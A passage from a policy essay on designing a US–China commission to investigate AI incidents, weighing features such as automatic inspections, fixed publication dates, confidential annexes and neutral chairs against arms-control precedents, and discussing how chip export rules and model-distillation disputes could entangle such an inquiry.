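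The evidence for an **automatic start** is better. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed that a country could not refuse a request to inspect its military activities. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. American inspectors carried out one such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

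In February 2022, with Russian troops massed near its border, Ukraine used a successor agreement, the Vienna Document, to demand an explanation. Russia had 48 hours to reply and did not. An automatic duty seems to work when both governments want to reassure each other and to fail when one is planning an attack. Failure can still be informative, because others can see a refusal to start more easily than slow progress in negotiations over terms.

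A fixed publication date would have helped in the Wuhan study, whose leaders dropped a planned interim report and postponed the full one. The joint team in Syria had a fixed date, and its report on Khan Shaykhun came out on time. Russia had just vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, but the existing mandate had more than three weeks left. However, opponents can use a known date to decide when to act. The date protects a report only if neither government can dissolve the commission first, and a government can still reject the findings once they are published.

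Confidential annexes make it easier to admit mistakes. The US Navy once stamped papers for the annual reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a Chinese admiral would probably not do the same today, when accusations often reach social media first. But a confidential finding cannot persuade other countries, and it may look like a cover-up if it leaks, as the Douma assessment did. An AI commission could put exploit code and customers' names in a confidential annex, but it should publish every conclusion and every disagreement among its members.

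A neutral chair can settle arguments within a team but not between governments. The Wuhan study had a leader from each side and nobody to break a deadlock, so the two halves had to negotiate the text. Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the joint team in Syria when it reported on Khan Shaykhun, but Russia still rejected the report. A neutral chair may mainly help convince third countries, which can more easily believe a finding that neither party controlled.

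The table gives a rough judgement of how far each feature would help, including the exclusion of attribution.

| Feature | If a state breaks off contact over another quarrel | If a state wants concessions for access | If a state rejects or tries to rewrite the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian hosts | Slight help | No help | No help |
| No attribution | Some help, since the inquiry is less of an accusation | Some help | Helps with accidents, much less with attacks |
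| Automatic start | Some help, though a state can ignore it | Ends bargaining over whether to begin, but not over each record | No help |
| Fixed publication date | Lets the others publish what they have | Some help, since stalling gains less | Stops endless redrafting, but not rejection |
| Confidential annexes | Slight help | Considerable help with real secrets | Could help or hurt |
| Neutral chair | No help | Can rule on what is relevant, but cannot seize it | Stops one side from rewriting the text; helps persuade third countries |

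None of these features helps much if a government breaks off contact altogether. The best protection is probably to do as much as possible beforehand. If developers have already lodged their hashes and saved their transcripts under domestic law, a commission can resume after an interruption with most of the evidence intact.

### Chips and copied models

Any American–Chinese inquiry would now face two disputes about the technology itself. One is over Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, on which the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides roughly a fifth of China's AI computing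 power.

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings". The incident channel is one of those understandings, so China could link it to the dispute over the rule. ChinaTalk says that the Treasury and the National Security Council had the rule written together. This increases the risk, because the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue for the United States.

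So far Beijing has kept the matters apart. The Shenzhen summit went ahead, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, told the newspaper that China was being patient but had "many options". Military contacts have also continued. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, before the rule appeared.

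This restraint may not last. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some overseas data centres serving Chinese companies will need American permission by 17 February to continue. An incident in those weeks would give either government an obvious bargaining chip.

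The evidence could also draw an inquiry into the chip dispute. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent, running on rented machines in Malaysia, caused an accident in the United States. The compute records would show when the agent ran, but they might also show how many advanced chips the company was renting and from whom. American officials could use that information to enforce the chip rule, so even an innocent company would have a reason to hide the records. A promise not to use them for enforcement would be hard to police. It would be safer for the commission's outside members to examine the full records and show the American member only the entries for the agent.

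The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission. Lin reports that OpenAI also said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

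Incident transcripts contain the same kind of reasoning. A Chinese developer could train a model on a collection as large as the one OpenAI gave METR and Redwood. An American company would therefore resist giving copies to Chinese investigators, even if the protocol clearly required it. Letting the investigators read the transcripts on the company's premises would remove most of the danger but slow the inquiry.

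The American agencies also combined a technical claim, that the firms had copied the models, with an attribution, that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China dismissed the accusation as "groundless". If a joint team had published only the records of which accounts sent which queries, China might have rejected those too, but other governments could have asked it which records were wrong.
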